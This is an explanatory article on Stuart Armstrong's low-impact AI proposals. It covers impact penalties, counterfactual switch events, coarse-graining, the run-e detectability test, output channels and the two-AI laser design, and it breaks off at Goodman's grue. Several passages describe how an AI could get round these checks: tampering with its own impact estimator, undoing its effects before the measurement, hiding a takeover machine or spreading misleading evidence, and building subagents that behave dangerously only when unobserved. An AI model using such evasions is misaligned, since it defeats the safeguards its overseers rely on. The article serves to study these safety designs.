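# Stuart Armstrong's Proposal to Measure an AI's Impact by Sampling the Future

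## Comparing the world with the AI to the world without it

Some researchers hope to build powerful AI systems that have low impact, or reduced impact, meaning that they do their task and otherwise leave the future much as it would have been without them. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked on the idea between 2012 and 2015, mostly in posts on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. His method compares the futures we should expect if the AI is turned on and if it stays off, and penalises the AI for the difference. In one of several ways he tried to measure that difference, an imagined superintelligence samples data from the world about 50 years later, and the AI's impact depends on how much data the superintelligence needs to tell whether the AI was turned on.

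Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, a colleague at the institute, gave the fullest account of the approach in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a paper they wrote in 2015 and released as a preprint in 2017. They start with ordinary goals, such as making paperclips, filtering the spam from an account, or curing a person's cancer. A weak AI would pursue these much as its owners intend, by improving a factory or sorting messages. A very powerful one could take over the Earth's resources to mass-produce paperclips and then move on to the other planets, and the bare goal "make paperclips" favours this because it yields more paperclips. It could also end spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body.

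The usual remedy is to write exceptions into the goal, such as don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone and don't reduce people's freedom. The list has to grow with the AI's power, because a more powerful AI can do harm in more ways, and it protects only against harms that somebody thought of. Low impact is an attempt to avoid writing the list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who founded LessWrong, argues in *Low impact* (2016) that which changes count as "bad" or "important" depends on human values, which are complicated and easy to get wrong. He hopes that "have fewer side effects" will turn out to have a simple core. Armstrong (2012) also gives a practical reason in *The mathematics of reduced impact*: an AI that changes little gives people time to correct their errors and improve their security.

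### A goal with a penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's overall goal as

U = u − μR

Here u measures how well the AI does its task, for instance by counting paperclips. R, the impact measure, represents how much the AI's behaviour changes the world. The weight μ is the penalty, in units of u, for each unit of impact. The AI chooses whichever plan has the highest expected U.

The task score u needs an upper limit that the AI should be able to approach easily. In Armstrong's 2012 example, an AI gains from each paperclip up to a thousand and gains nothing after that. Without the limit, enough paperclips would outweigh any penalty. With it, conquering the planet can add only a little to u, such as by making the AI slightly more certain that the thousand paperclips exist. The penalty R has no upper limit in the general scheme, so that more impact always means a larger penalty. The AI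 can also do nothing, and if that scores zero on both terms, it will never accept a plan whose penalty is larger than the maximum value of u.

### The switch event

To calculate R, the AI needs a baseline to compare its effects against. Armstrong used the world in which the AI was never turned on. The world as it was when the AI was turned on would be a poor baseline, because people keep changing the world. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, that an AI that counts every departure from the starting state as impact has a reason to stop people from changing the world.

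The world without the AI is imaginary, and there are many ways to imagine it. The builders might have run out of money, a government might have banned the project, or nobmight have known how to build such a machine. Each of these worlds has its own history and future, and most differ from ours in ways unrelated to what the AI does.

Armstrong's solution was to give the AI a small chance of not turning on. The signal that turns it on travels along a wire and passes through something slightly unreliable. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking the signal. X is the event that the signal gets through. If the gas blocks it (¬X, "not X"), the AI stays off. The baseline is the set of futures one should expect given ¬X, which share their history with the actual world until the signal reaches the gas.

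The small chance of failure is there for a mathematical reason. The probability of some outcome A given ¬X is

P(A|¬X) = P(A and ¬X) / P(¬X)

and if the switch could never fail, this would mean dividing by zero. Any chance above zero will do, however small, so the designers can have an AI that almost certainly comes on and still have a well-defined alternative. The distribution P has to be a prior one, from before the AI learned the result, because an AI that is running already knows that X happened. It also has to be able to find the event X in its picture of the world. Armstrong conceded this in 2012 but thought it a much simpler problem than those facing other ways of defining the alternative.

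Armstrong and Levinstein add a sealed box around the machine to stop people from noticing whether the AI is on, since their reactions would themselves make the two futures differ. Boxes in AI safety usually have a different purpose, which is to keep an AI from acting on the outside world.

The early posts split the work between two AIs. In the 2012 version, a "master" AI's only action is to write the source code of a second AI, the "disciple", which carries out the task. The random event either erases this code or leaves it intact. The master judges the code by comparing the two outcomes, so it checks the impact before the disciple exists.

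In February 2013 Armstrong gave this design a timeline in a post titled *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*. The master writes its code. At 30 minutes a random event decides whether a copy of the code goes through to become the disciple. At one hour an explosion erases the traces, so that the outcome of the event can't be worked out from leftover equipment. Armstrong assumed that the AI "can't unravel chaos", meaning that it can't predict the eventual effects of tiny disturbances in a system like the weather. The design depends heavily on this assumption, because copying a file moves electrons, and over enough time moving electrons changes the weather everywhere. If the AI could work out how, it would foresee many storms resulting from even its most harmless plan.

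### Coarse-graining

An obvious measure of impact, the sum of the gaps between P(w|X) and P(w|¬X) over every possible world w, fails because it is nearly the same whatever the disciple does. A complete description of a world includes whether the disciple is running in it, so every world has a probability of practically zero given either X or ¬X. The gaps therefore add up to about 2, the largest possible total. A disciple that makes a thousand paperclips and stops gets the same penalty as one that conquers the planet, so the penalty doesn't affect which plan the disciple chooses.

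Armstrong's repair is coarse-graining: grouping worlds that agree on chosen variables, so that smaller differences don't count. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* he proposed a huge collection of measurements, among them the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city and ticket prices for travelling circuses. He called this "twenty (million) questions". By 2015 it was "twenty billion questions", and the examples included air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write V for the full list of values in a given world. Two worlds with the same V count as the same world, with or without an AI in a box somewhere. Armstrong and Levinstein then define the penalty as the largest gap for any single V:

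R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|

One can also add up the gaps over every possible V, which is closer to the 2012 version.

Nobody has to measure the billions of variables, because they only define the groups and the AI estimates the probabilities itself. The definitions can also be imperfect. "The Shanghai closing numbers" can mean whatever signal comes down a particular wire, and if the exchange shuts down and the wire carries noise, the noise will still sort worlds into groups. Some variables can't be used, such as the AI's own electricity use, which would reveal X directly. A whole country's electricity use could work if the AI's share is too small to detect in the total.

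The variables are meant to reveal a takeover early. An AI that already controlled the world could set every one of them to its expected value, so the scheme relies on the AI being unable to gain that much power without disturbing at least one of them along the way. Armstrong therefore didn't want to average the deviations, because a single one is what matters. In the comments under the 2012 post, he compared this to a guard reporting that every camera is clear except one, which is broken. He applied the same rule to time, taking the worst moment as the penalty, so that an AI could not escape it by seizing the world and resetting the variables afterwards.

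The AI should also estimate P(V|X) and P(V|¬X) separately before subtracting. Suppose it can predict that being switched on will shift a hurricane, but not where. Its forecast for any given coast is then the same whether or not it is switched on, so the difference is about zero. If it estimated the difference directly, it would find a large one, because the hurricane would be in a different place. Armstrong therefore wanted variables that respond unpredictably to small disturbances and predictably to large ones, which he called "a tall order". Yudkowsky separately objected that such an AI would exert enormous power to cancel its own effects.

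Choosing the variables also requires value judgments. A purely physical measure would give absurd results, as Naiff and Goel show by repeating an example of Armstrong's. An AI's actions might slightly unbalance the Earth, which over a billion years would noticeably shift the orbits of the planets. Measured by mass moved, killing every human being would be trivial in comparison. Somebody therefore has to decide that people matter more than orbits. That is a smaller job than writing down all of human ethics, and the list of questions is long enough to tolerate many mistakes, but the need for such decisions weakens the claim that low impact avoids the problem of values.

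### Choosing the weight

Suppose, for example, that the coarse-graining leaves only three kinds of future, and that the AI can carry out a modest plan, take over the world or do nothing.

| | Ordinary growth | Slump | Upheaval | Task score u | Summed penalty R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI off, or does nothing | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Takeover | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 1.86 |

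The modest plan moves two of the probabilities by 0.01 each, for a total of 0.02. The takeover moves them by 0.69, 0.24 and 0.93, for a total of 1.86. With no penalty, the takeover scores 0.049 higher than the modest plan. The modest plan scores higher once μ × (1.86 − 0.02) exceeds 0.049, which happens when μ is above about 0.027. It also beats doing nothing as long as 0.02μ is less than 0.95, so μ must stay below 47.5. For any μ between about 0.027 and 47.5, the AI chooses the modest plan and does its job without taking over.

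That range is comfortable because of the invented numbers. The penalty that uses the largest gap is much more sensitive to how finely one divides the futures than the penalty that uses the sum. In the table, the largest gap for the takeover is 0.93. If each of the three futures is split into a thousand equally likely varieties, that figure drops to 0.00093, although the takeover is exactly as bad as before. The sum stays at 1.86. With billions of variables, the number of groups is astronomically large, and under the largest-gap rule the right μ would have to grow to match. These formulas also limit R to 1 for the largest gap and 2 for the sum, although the general scheme was supposed to have a penalty without a ceiling. This makes the choice of μ even more important.

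Armstrong and Levinstein did not expect anyone to calculate the right μ in advance. They also thought it unsafe to use the natural procedure, which is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until something useful happens. The designers might take a million steps down through the range where the AI does nothing, and the next step might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one.

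There may also be no safe range. Once people can see that the AI has done something, the news spreads, others comment on it, and it might affect economic policy or the whole later development of AI. A capable AI could foresee some of this and would then estimate that every useful action has a large impact. In 2012 Armstrong assumed that this social effect would not occur, though he suggested that committing to run a million such experiments might make any single one less newsworthy. By 2015 he and Levinstein had turned to a different way of getting something useful out of the AI, which was to exempt chosen results from the penalty.

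### If the switch fails

All of this assumes that the world given ¬X is a fair picture of the world without the AI. One of two reasons to doubt this is that a failed switch can be evidence of other events. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability, which they say in a note is for simplicity. Conditioning on ¬X means asking what else is likely to be true if the signal failed. If power cuts sometimes block the signal, futures with a failed signal will include more power cuts than usual, and the AI will be comparing itself with a world that has more of them. A causal model would instead set the switch to "failed" and leave everything before it unchanged. Armstrong compared the two approaches in a later post, *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*, and found problems with both. The causal answer depends on which way one draws the arrows between causes and effects, and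 the same facts often allow more than one drawing.

The other reason is that people will react. Engineers who press the button and see nothing happen will most likely press it again. The world without the AI then becomes a world that gets the same AI slightly later. In the invented example, if a retry were certain and the second AI behaved just like the first, the two futures would match for every plan. The modest plan and the takeover would both have a penalty of zero, so the takeover would score higher, 0.999 to 0.95, however large μ was.

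Armstrong and Levinstein knew about this problem and pointed to two possible fixes. In *Humans get different counterfactuals*, Armstrong (2015) puts an extra gate in front of the switch. The gate blocks the signal one time in a hundred, the switch itself perhaps one time in a million, and people cannot tell which of them failed. When nothing happens, they will conclude with about 99.99 per cent confidence that the gate failed. A one-in-a-hundred failure would not make them doubt their whole model of the world, and it is likely enough that they can plan for it and commit beforehand to leaving the AI off. The AI still uses only the switch to define its baseline. The fix depends on people keeping that commitment while an expensive machine sits idle.

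*Acausal trade barriers* (Armstrong, 2015) is the source of the other fix. It deals with AIs that cooperate without any contact because each can work out what the other would do. Armstrong subtracts from an AI's score whatever it would expect to score if it had never been turned on. In his example, two AIs each make ten of the items the other values, and both lose all their gain from the arrangement because each would have received its ten anyway. An AI that counts on a second attempt to turn it on is in a similar position, since it too expects things to happen without it. The subtraction changes what the AI gets credit for, but the baseline still includes the AI turned on at the second attempt. Armstrong and Levinstein wrote only that the method could be adapted, and left the details for elsewhere.

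According to an objection raised on LessWrong, waiting a while before trying again does not solve the problem either. Suppose the replacement would be turned on three months later. Both AIs could build a device that destroys the world after four months, so the first AI would change nothing relative to its baseline. Using a different kind of AI as the replacement doesn't help. If that kind is safe, the low-impact AI was unnecessary. If it is dangerous, the baseline already contains a disaster, and an AI that matches its baseline is free to cause one. The objection does not apply if people would really do without any such AI after a failure, a commitment that Armstrong's extra gate was supposed to make easier.

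The same problem can arise without a failed switch. Yudkowsky describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over all of it if the other does nothing. Either one's inaction would change almost nothing, so each counts its own impact as close to zero even though together they transform the world. He credits Armstrong with noticing this first. He adds that an AI could build its own backup, and that this might not register as impact because the two AIs together would take the same steps the first would have taken alone.

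## Judging impact by sampling data from the future

Coarse-graining requires somebody to choose the variables. In *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong (2013) tried a measure that needs no list of variables. Suppose that in 50 years we searched the Earth and the surrounding solar system for evidence of whether a certain Mr. Y had ever existed. If the most thorough search found nothing either way, Mr. Y probably changed very little. Armstrong applied the same reasoning to AI. An AI had a low impact if nobody could tell 50 years later whether it ever ran.

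Armstrong and Levinstein give the similar example of a 19th-century Londoner who left no surviving record. They warn that it matters how we describe such a person. Nobody can now tell whether there was a serial killer called Jack the Ripper who began 1888 with exactly 100,000 hairs, but the doubt is mostly about the number of hairs, and his murders had plenty of impact. For an AI, the question should therefore be only whether it was on.

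Armstrong offered undetectability as a sufficient but not necessary condition for low impact, since many things that people notice are harmless. But the condition covers only lasting effects. A commenter on the post pointed out that the AI could simulate people without restriction. If simulated people can suffer, the AI could make them suffer and then erase them, and nobody would find a trace 50 years later.

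### The future slice and the two reasoners

Human investigators would be poor judges of an AI's impact, because a powerful AI might fool them or kill them all. Armstrong instead used an imaginary reasoner called P, an idealised version of the AI's own probability module with almost unlimited memory and time. P receives data called S, which gives the position and velocity of every particle 50 years from now. Nothing can get from today to year 60 without passing through year 50, so an AI that planned to act in year 60 would have to leave something in S for P to find.

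P then works out the likelihood ratio

P(S|X,B) / P(S|¬X,B)

where B is background knowledge about the world before the AI's switch either worked or failed. The ratio is the number of times more probable the data are if the AI was on than if it was off. A ratio of 1,000 is strong evidence that it was on, a ratio of 1/1,000 is strong evidence that it was off, and a ratio close to 1 tells P almost nothing.

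The AI has to choose its actions before any of this data exists, so it uses P′, the limited module it actually has, to estimate what P would conclude. P′ can't carry out P's calculations, but Armstrong assumed that it could make sensible guesses about them, such as whether P would be less uncertain about some question. The penalty in the 2013 post is the average likelihood ratio that P′ expects P to find.

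An AI that is running is practically certain of X, so it averages over the futures that follow from X. Write p for the probability of a particular slice given X, and q for its probability given ¬X. If P′ agrees with P about these probabilities and q is never zero, the average ratio is the sum of p × (p/q) over all possible slices, which is equal to

1 + Σ (p − q)²/q

No term in the sum can be negative, so the average is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when p equals q for every slice. Suppose there are two slices, each with a probability of 0.5 if the AI is off, and a plan raises the probability of one of them to 0.9. The average ratio is then 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 1.64. With no task to do, the AI would try to make the future look as if it had never been on, which Armstrong called "a very complicated way of doing nothing".

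A very small q can make this penalty enormous. A slice with a probability of one in a trillion if the AI is on, and one in 10³⁰ if it is off, adds a million to the average. In *Low impact*, Yudkowsky recalls being alarmed by an impact penalty on a whiteboard because its denominator could come very close to zero. He doesn't say whose penalty it was. An AI with such a penalty would spend all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties.

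### Too good a detective

The opposite worry is that P would detect every AI, even a harmless one. Armstrong's proposal therefore puts the AI in a closed room for privacy. After an hour, the designers overwrite its memory and shake the room vigorously, which blurs whatever traces a harmless AI leaves. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, a reasoner with perfect data could work backwards from the slice to find out what happened in the room. To prevent this, Armstrong proposed making the data in S slightly noisy.

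A commenter objected that the amount of noise would have to be exactly right, since too much would hide a takeover and too little would expose every AI. Armstrong replied that a wide range of noise levels would work. He said that a little noise is enough to hide what happened in a closed room 50 years earlier, but even a lot of noise would not hide a takeover, if only because people would have recorded it and broadcast messages about it. He added that with too little noise, the AI would just do nothing.

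By 2015 Armstrong and Levinstein accepted that P, given the whole slice, might always detect the AI, however little it did. Detection alone would then be useless as a measure of impact. The amount of data P needs to detect the AI could still be informative, because an AI that changes more of the world leaves traces in more of the data.

### The run-e test

Armstrong had worked out a sampling version with Yudkowsky, who visited the institute in November 2013. In *Reduced impact in practice*, Armstrong (2014) imagines two computers in similarly shielded rooms. One runs "clippy", an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The other runs "run-e", a simple program that works through the digits of the number e until somebody deletes it. Both computers have the same kind of slightly unreliable switch. Run-e is about as harmless as a running program can be, but it still gives off a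 little radiation, which leaves some evidence behind.

Fifty years later, an imaginary superintelligence draws random pieces of data about the particles in the universe. It continues until the data favour either clippy being on or clippy being off by 90 to 1. It does the same for run-e. Clippy has low impact if the superintelligence should expect to need at least as much data for clippy as for run-e. A clippy that had filled the universe with paperclips would fail this test almost immediately, because there would be paperclips everywhere, little unprocessed iron in the crusts of planets, and light carrying images of the factories through space.

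The samples are pieces of data from within a future. The "random sampling" in the post's title refers to the superintelligence's sampling of particles. P′ has to average over the futures it considers possible, but the method does not involve simulating thousands of whole futures and counting how many turned out badly.

Armstrong used a likelihood ratio instead of a final probability because the two switches might not be equally reliable. Suppose clippy's switch works 99 times for every failure and run-e's works 999 times. Data that favour "on" by 90 to 1 then lead to final odds of 8,910 to 1 for clippy and 89,910 to 1 for run-e, even though the evidence is equally strong. Comparing clippy with run-e also means the designers don't have to decide how much evidence is too much. A cleverer superintelligence or more precise data would make both programs easier to detect.

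An invented example gives an idea of the amounts involved. Suppose that each sample is an independent yes/no observation, such as whether a random piece of matter is part of a paperclip. The chance of a "yes" is p if the program was on and q if it was off. If it was on, each sample adds on average

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The superintelligence therefore needs about ln 90 / D samples to reach 90 to 1, and ln 90 is about 4.5.

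| | Chance of "yes" if on | Chance of "yes" if off | D | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.61 | about 3 |
| Small lasting change | 0.501 | 0.5 | 0.000002 | about 2.25 million |
| Run-e | 0.500001 | 0.5 | 0.000000000002 | about 2.25 trillion |

The takeover fails the test by an enormous margin, but the small change also fails, because its effect is a thousand times larger than that of run-e. For small effects, D grows with the square of the change in probability, so the superintelligence needs only a millionth as much data to detect the small change as to detect run-e. The small change could be harmless and useful, such as a cured patient or a warehouse with a thousand extra paperclips. To pass, an AI must leave no more trace than a program that somebody deleted 50 years earlier. In *Low impact*, Yudkowsky doubts that we would want events to be unnoticeable.

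One could compare the AI with something more conspicuous than run-e, such as a small factory. Somebody would then have to decide how large a factory is safe, and the AI could do something much worse that was no easier to detect than the factory. A few tasks might pass even the strict test. In the 2013 post, Armstrong imagined paperclips constantly passing through the AI's room, with nobody counting them carefully, so that the AI could add a few without detection. For results that people would notice, he relied on an output channel, a route for messages that is exempt from the penalty.

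### Turning the test into a penalty

The run-e test gives a pass or a fail, whereas U = u − μR needs a number. Armstrong and Levinstein drop run-e and measure how much of the slice P needs to see. Write ρ for a fraction between 0 and 1, and g^ρ for a random sample containing that fraction of the data in the slice. R is then the smallest ρ for which

E′[P(g^ρ|X,B) / P(g^ρ|¬X,B)] > 10

or for which the same average with the ratio turned upside down is above 10. E′ is the average that P′ expects. The authors acknowledge that the threshold of 10 is somewhat arbitrary.

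An average ratio can pass 10 before P has good evidence. In the takeover example, a "yes" has a ratio of 50 and a "no" has a ratio of about 0.5, and each comes up half the time. The average after one sample is already about 25, even though half the time that sample is slight evidence for the wrong answer. If the AI is sure that it is on and P′ agrees with P, the average of the inverted ratio can never be above 1, so that half of the definition has no effect.

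R would also work backwards as a penalty, because it grows as the AI becomes harder to detect. If the slice in the invented example contains a trillion samples, R is about one trillionth for the takeover, 0.0000006 for the small change and 0.6 for run-e. Subtracting μR would therefore penalise the takeover least and reward the AI for being conspicuous.

The designers would have to use 1/R as the penalty. The penalties would then be about a trillion for the takeover, 1.7 million for the small change and 1.7 for run-e. These are in the right order, but the weight μ would have to be tiny for the AI to accept even the small change. If the designers used 1 − R instead, the takeover and the small change would both have a penalty of almost exactly 1, so the AI would have little reason to prefer the small change. An AI that P could never detect has no R, so the designers would have to set its penalty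 to zero separately.

Even after this repair, the penalty would measure how widely an AI's traces are spread, which may have little to do with how much they matter. Harmless dust scattered across the solar system could show up in random samples much sooner than a plague that killed everyone on Earth and affected nothing else.

### Ways around the test

Armstrong found an "obvious failure mode" in the run-e test. Clippy could take over, find out whether run-e had been on, and spread that information across the universe along with its paperclips. Run-e would then be as easy to detect as clippy, and clippy would pass the test despite having an enormous impact.

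Armstrong's repair in *Reduced impact in practice* is to count only independent evidence, meaning evidence for run-e that is not also evidence for clippy. A universe covered in messages reading "run-e lived!" is strong evidence that clippy was on, so the messages would no longer count. He wrote that the point needed more thought, and he gave no formula for independence. Almost any data might be very slight evidence about clippy. If the superintelligence had to throw out all such data, it might have nothing left to detect run-e with, and no AI could pass. If it could keep data that were only weak evidence about clippy, somebody would have to decide how weak, and clippy could try to stay under that limit. Another possible repair is to base the standard on how detectable run-e would be if clippy stayed off, because clippy's actions could not then affect it.

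Clippy could also try to undo its impact. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* suggested that an AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year restoring the world to how it would have been without the AI. Armstrong thought it practically impossible to do this unnoticed. The AI would have to put all the materials back, recreate the art and engineering of the missing decades, and make new people with false memories. Light that left the solar system in the first year would also be about 49 light years away, and nothing could catch up with it. The AI could surround the solar system with mirrors beforehand, but then it would have to hide the mirrors and the gaps left by the material it used to build them.

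To make hiding harder still, Armstrong suggested making the data more precise further from the Earth, where escaping light would reveal what the AI had done. The commenter had proposed a second slice at 60 years, and Armstrong answered that the whole period between 50 and 60 years could be one thick slice. The commenter then suggested how the AI might block the escaping light. In the post, the AI's task is to aim a laser at a comet heading for the Earth. It might aim so that the comet breaks up into a cloud of dust that hides the Earth from the rest of the universe for 49 years. The commenter also worried that if the data near the Earth were too imprecise, they might miss changes that matter to people. Armstrong called the dust cloud an interesting thought and said he would consider it further.

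Random sampling creates another loophole that using the full slice does not. Suppose the AI hides a small machine in a cave and sets it to start a takeover in year 61. With the full slice, P would find the machine. Random samples of the universe would almost never include it, and the superintelligence might need as much data to infer its existence as to detect run-e. A thicker slice gives the superintelligence longer to find the machine, but the AI can set a later date.

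The AI might also attack the calculation that judges its impact. Another commenter suggested that an AI could plant something in the slice to deceive or disable P. Armstrong replied that P is an abstract calculation with no hardware to damage, but he took the security of P′ more seriously. Armstrong and Levinstein explain that the AI computes the penalty with its own P′, so an AI that altered P′ could make a dangerous plan appear to have a low impact. An AI committed to low impact should want its later versions to keep that commitment, but they do not find this argument fully reassuring. They want a mathematical definition of P′, since an AI can physically tamper with anything defined as the output of a particular machine. Naiff and Goel think an AI would be more tempted to tamper with P′ than with a reward signal, because a false picture of the world would free it to pursue its goals in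 the real one. They found little research on the problem.

### Has anyone built it?

Nobody appears to have implemented the run-e test. It defines low impact by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from data that nobody could collect, and a real AI could only estimate that conclusion. In their 2023 review, Naiff and Goel describe the undetectability measure only as a proposal.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) may describe the working system most similar to Armstrong's proposal. The system is a benchmark for the side effects of AI agents, built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. When an agent finishes a level, the benchmark lets the grid continue without it and records 1,000 later states. It also records 1,000 states from a copy of the level in which the agent never acted. It then compares how often each type of cell appears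 in each position in the two sets, using the earth-mover distance, which is roughly the amount of work needed to rearrange one pattern into the other.

This measures the size of the difference between two simulated worlds. It does not use an ideal reasoner or count the evidence needed to tell the worlds apart. Sampling error still limits what it can detect. In levels with random elements, two sets of 1,000 states differ by about 10 per cent of the average number of randomly changing cells, even if no agent acted in either. This error shrinks only with the square root of the number of states. Wainwright and Eckersley intended the measure only for testing finished agents, because an agent trained on it could learn to avoid the side effects in the benchmark without learning to avoid side effects in general.

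## Getting useful work from a low-impact AI

In 2013 Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, argued to Armstrong that anything worth asking an AI for will change the future, so an AI with a strict impact penalty will either refuse the task or do it and hide the result. Armstrong replied that the penalty depends on whether the AI itself can tell the two worlds apart, so effects it can't predict, like the path of the shifted hurricane, would not count. He conceded that he still didn't know how to get useful work out of such an AI.

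His reply doesn't help with tasks whose main effect is both large and easy to predict. In the comet example from *Reduced impact AI*, an AI that supplies the laser's coordinates can confidently predict that doing so will save the planet. Armstrong's later designs therefore permit one large effect and penalise the rest. They rely on people being much better at describing the good result they want than at listing every bad one.

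### The output channel

The output channel is the simplest of these designs. Write O for the exempt message, which in this case is the coordinates. If the AI's switch works, the AI sends O. If the switch fails, the output wire is connected to a noisy gas, and random changes in pressure type out a message instead. The gas would almost never type the right coordinates, but the penalty considers only the case in which it does. For the future slice S, the likelihood ratio becomes

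P(S|X,O,B) / P(S|¬X,Õ,B)

where Õ is the same message typed by the gas. In both cases people receive the right coordinates, fire the laser and destroy the comet, so the comet's destruction doesn't count as impact. If the AI also copied itself onto other computers, there would be traces of this only in the first case, and the penalty would rise. The AI should therefore send the coordinates and turn itself off.

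Armstrong added the separate symbol Õ after Daniel Dewey pointed out a mistake. If you knew that the switch had failed and then found perfect coordinates on the wire, you would conclude that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, had turned the AI on, not that the gas had produced them by chance. The baseline would then contain the AI, so the formula has to specify that the gas produced the message.

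A commenter doubted that this was enough. A random 100-byte message has about one chance in 10²⁴¹ of matching a given one, so almost any other explanation for a match is more likely than chance, including aliens who control the gas as a prank. An AI that accepted such an explanation might have a high impact on our world even if its impact would be low in the world it imagines. The commenter suggested asking for the answer one bit at a time, so that no message would be very improbable.

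The exemption does not make the message itself safe. The AI could choose coordinates that make the laser shrink the comet and send what remains into a city. With a longer message, it might persuade someone to release it. Armstrong agreed that the channel was "intrinsically unsafe" and described the design as a "no back channels for action" AI more than a low-impact one. The designers have to control the message another way, such as by accepting only a pair of numbers. That may be reasonable for aiming a laser, but another commenter thought some requests, such as how to build the laser, might have no safe range of answers.

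Someone else asked why this was better than locking the AI in a box with a single wire coming out. Armstrong admitted that there was little difference for the moment if the box was very good. A third commenter did see a difference, because as an AI becomes more capable, it gets better at escaping from a box but also at keeping its impact low if that is its goal.

### Conditioning on success

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggested exempting a successful result instead of the message. They begin by replacing the gas with something that can produce a sensible message, such as a person, a chatbot or a random choice from a list, so that a sensible message no longer reveals that the AI was on. This change alone would make the AI useless, because it could best avoid the penalty by imitating the substitute perfectly.

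In one example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. If the AI is off, a random selector picks one. If the chosen stock later does better than all the others, the owners announce this, and A is the event of that announcement. The penalty compares the future given X and A, in which the AI picked the winner, with the future given ¬X and A, in which the random selector picked it by chance.

The random selector has a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking the winner, so a world in which it does is unusual but not bizarre. The AI can raise that chance as far as its skill allows without penalty, so Armstrong and Levinstein call it a "probability pump". If the AI made its stock win by sabotaging the other 999 companies, the world would look very different from one with a lucky pick, and the penalty would be large.

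Giving the AI the goal of causing the announcement would be dangerous, since it could do so without picking a good stock. Using the announcement as a condition is safer because the baseline has no AI to fake it, so the announcement is good evidence that the stock really won.

The method works only for results that could plausibly happen by luck. Ten winning picks in a row would have a one in 10³⁰ chance, and a world where that happened would probably be strange in other ways, for instance because somebody had rigged the selector. The comparison also covers only futures in which the owners make the announcement. The designers would need another comparison for futures in which the stock loses, or the AI could do anything in those.

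### Two AIs and one laser

Armstrong felt that exempting a channel was a kind of cheating, so in April 2015 he described a design that doesn't need an exempt channel. In his example, an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and a laser needs an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate to hit it. Two AIs, which Armstrong and Levinstein call Alice and Bob, each supply one coordinate.

Let Y be the event that the other AI is on. Each AI chooses the plan with the highest value of

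E[u − μR | ¬Y]

Each AI has the usual goal and penalty, averaged only over futures in which the other AI is off. Alice's task is to give the correct x-coordinate. If Bob is off, the laser will have the wrong y-coordinate and miss the asteroid whatever she does, so giving the correct x-coordinate has almost no impact, and she gives it. Bob gives the correct y-coordinate for the same reason. Both AIs are actually almost certain to be on, so the laser receives both coordinates and destroys the asteroid.

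Nobody has to deceive Alice about whether Bob is on. Even if she is practically certain that he is, her goal gives no weight to what happens in that case. If she tried to escape or hide something dangerous in her coordinate, that would have an impact even with Bob off, so the penalty would still apply.

Commenters found weaknesses in this setup. If Alice took seriously the possibility that the correct y-coordinate might reach the laser without Bob, her answer could save the planet even with Bob off, and the penalty would discourage her from giving it. Alice also has little reason to avoid harm that would come only after the asteroid hits, because it is likely to hit in the futures she cares about. One commenter imagined an AI that pays for more computers with a Ponzi scheme and recruits only people who won't want their money back before the asteroid arrives. In the real world the asteroid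 never arrives, and these people lose their savings.

Eleven days after posting the design, Armstrong described a flaw in it that he considered critical. Alice could build a robot, or subagent, that gives the correct coordinate and behaves harmlessly if Bob is off, but does something completely different if Bob is on. Her goal covers only the case where Bob is off, so nothing discourages her from building it. Bob is almost certainly on, so the robot would run the dangerous part of its program.

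Armstrong's first repair used another imaginary superintelligence, which would read Alice's output and try to work out whether Y had affected it. Alice would have to produce output that kept the superintelligence from finding out. A robot whose program doesn't depend on Y, even indirectly, should behave the same way whether Bob is on or off. Alice also can't foresee every situation the robot will meet, so Armstrong expected that she would have to make it safe in general. He thought the idea had potential but still had holes.

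### The president who didn't die

In June 2015 Armstrong turned this into a more general problem. He asked how designers could make an AI that behaves well under one condition also behave well under the opposite condition, when nobody can define "well". In his example, an AI is "nice" if the US president dies on 1 April, and the designers want it to be just as nice if the president lives. He chose a public event so that nobody could solve the problem by hiding the event from the AI. He then described six solutions that fail.

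One option is to assume that the good behaviour will carry over by itself. Suppose the vice president would start a nuclear war if he came to power. A nice AI might have the rule "if the vice president becomes president, launch a coup". If the president dies on 1 April, this has the same effect as the rule "launch a coup on 2 April". But if the president lives, the second rule overthrows a harmless government. Watching the AI only when the president dies would not reveal which rule it had.

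Another failed solution is to make the AI believe that the president is dead, whatever the evidence. It would then have to explain the president's public appearances as a conspiracy. The more it investigated without finding the conspirators, the more powerful it would think they were. It might still be nice, but in a way suited to a world of invisible conspiracies. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a similar problem with the laser. If Alice and Bob were robots that could see each other, each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it move, and nobody could predict what they would do.

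The last attempt on his list allows the AI's goals to depend only on other facts about the world, such as whether there is a nuclear war. But the AI could define a "fact" as "nuclear war if the president dies, and peace if the president lives". An AI that tries to prevent this will prevent war if the president dies and prevent peace if the president lives. The designers therefore need a way to rule out such definitions.

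### Grue and natural categories

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem with an invented colour, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and somebody has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support both the prediction that the next emerald will be green and the prediction that it will be blue.

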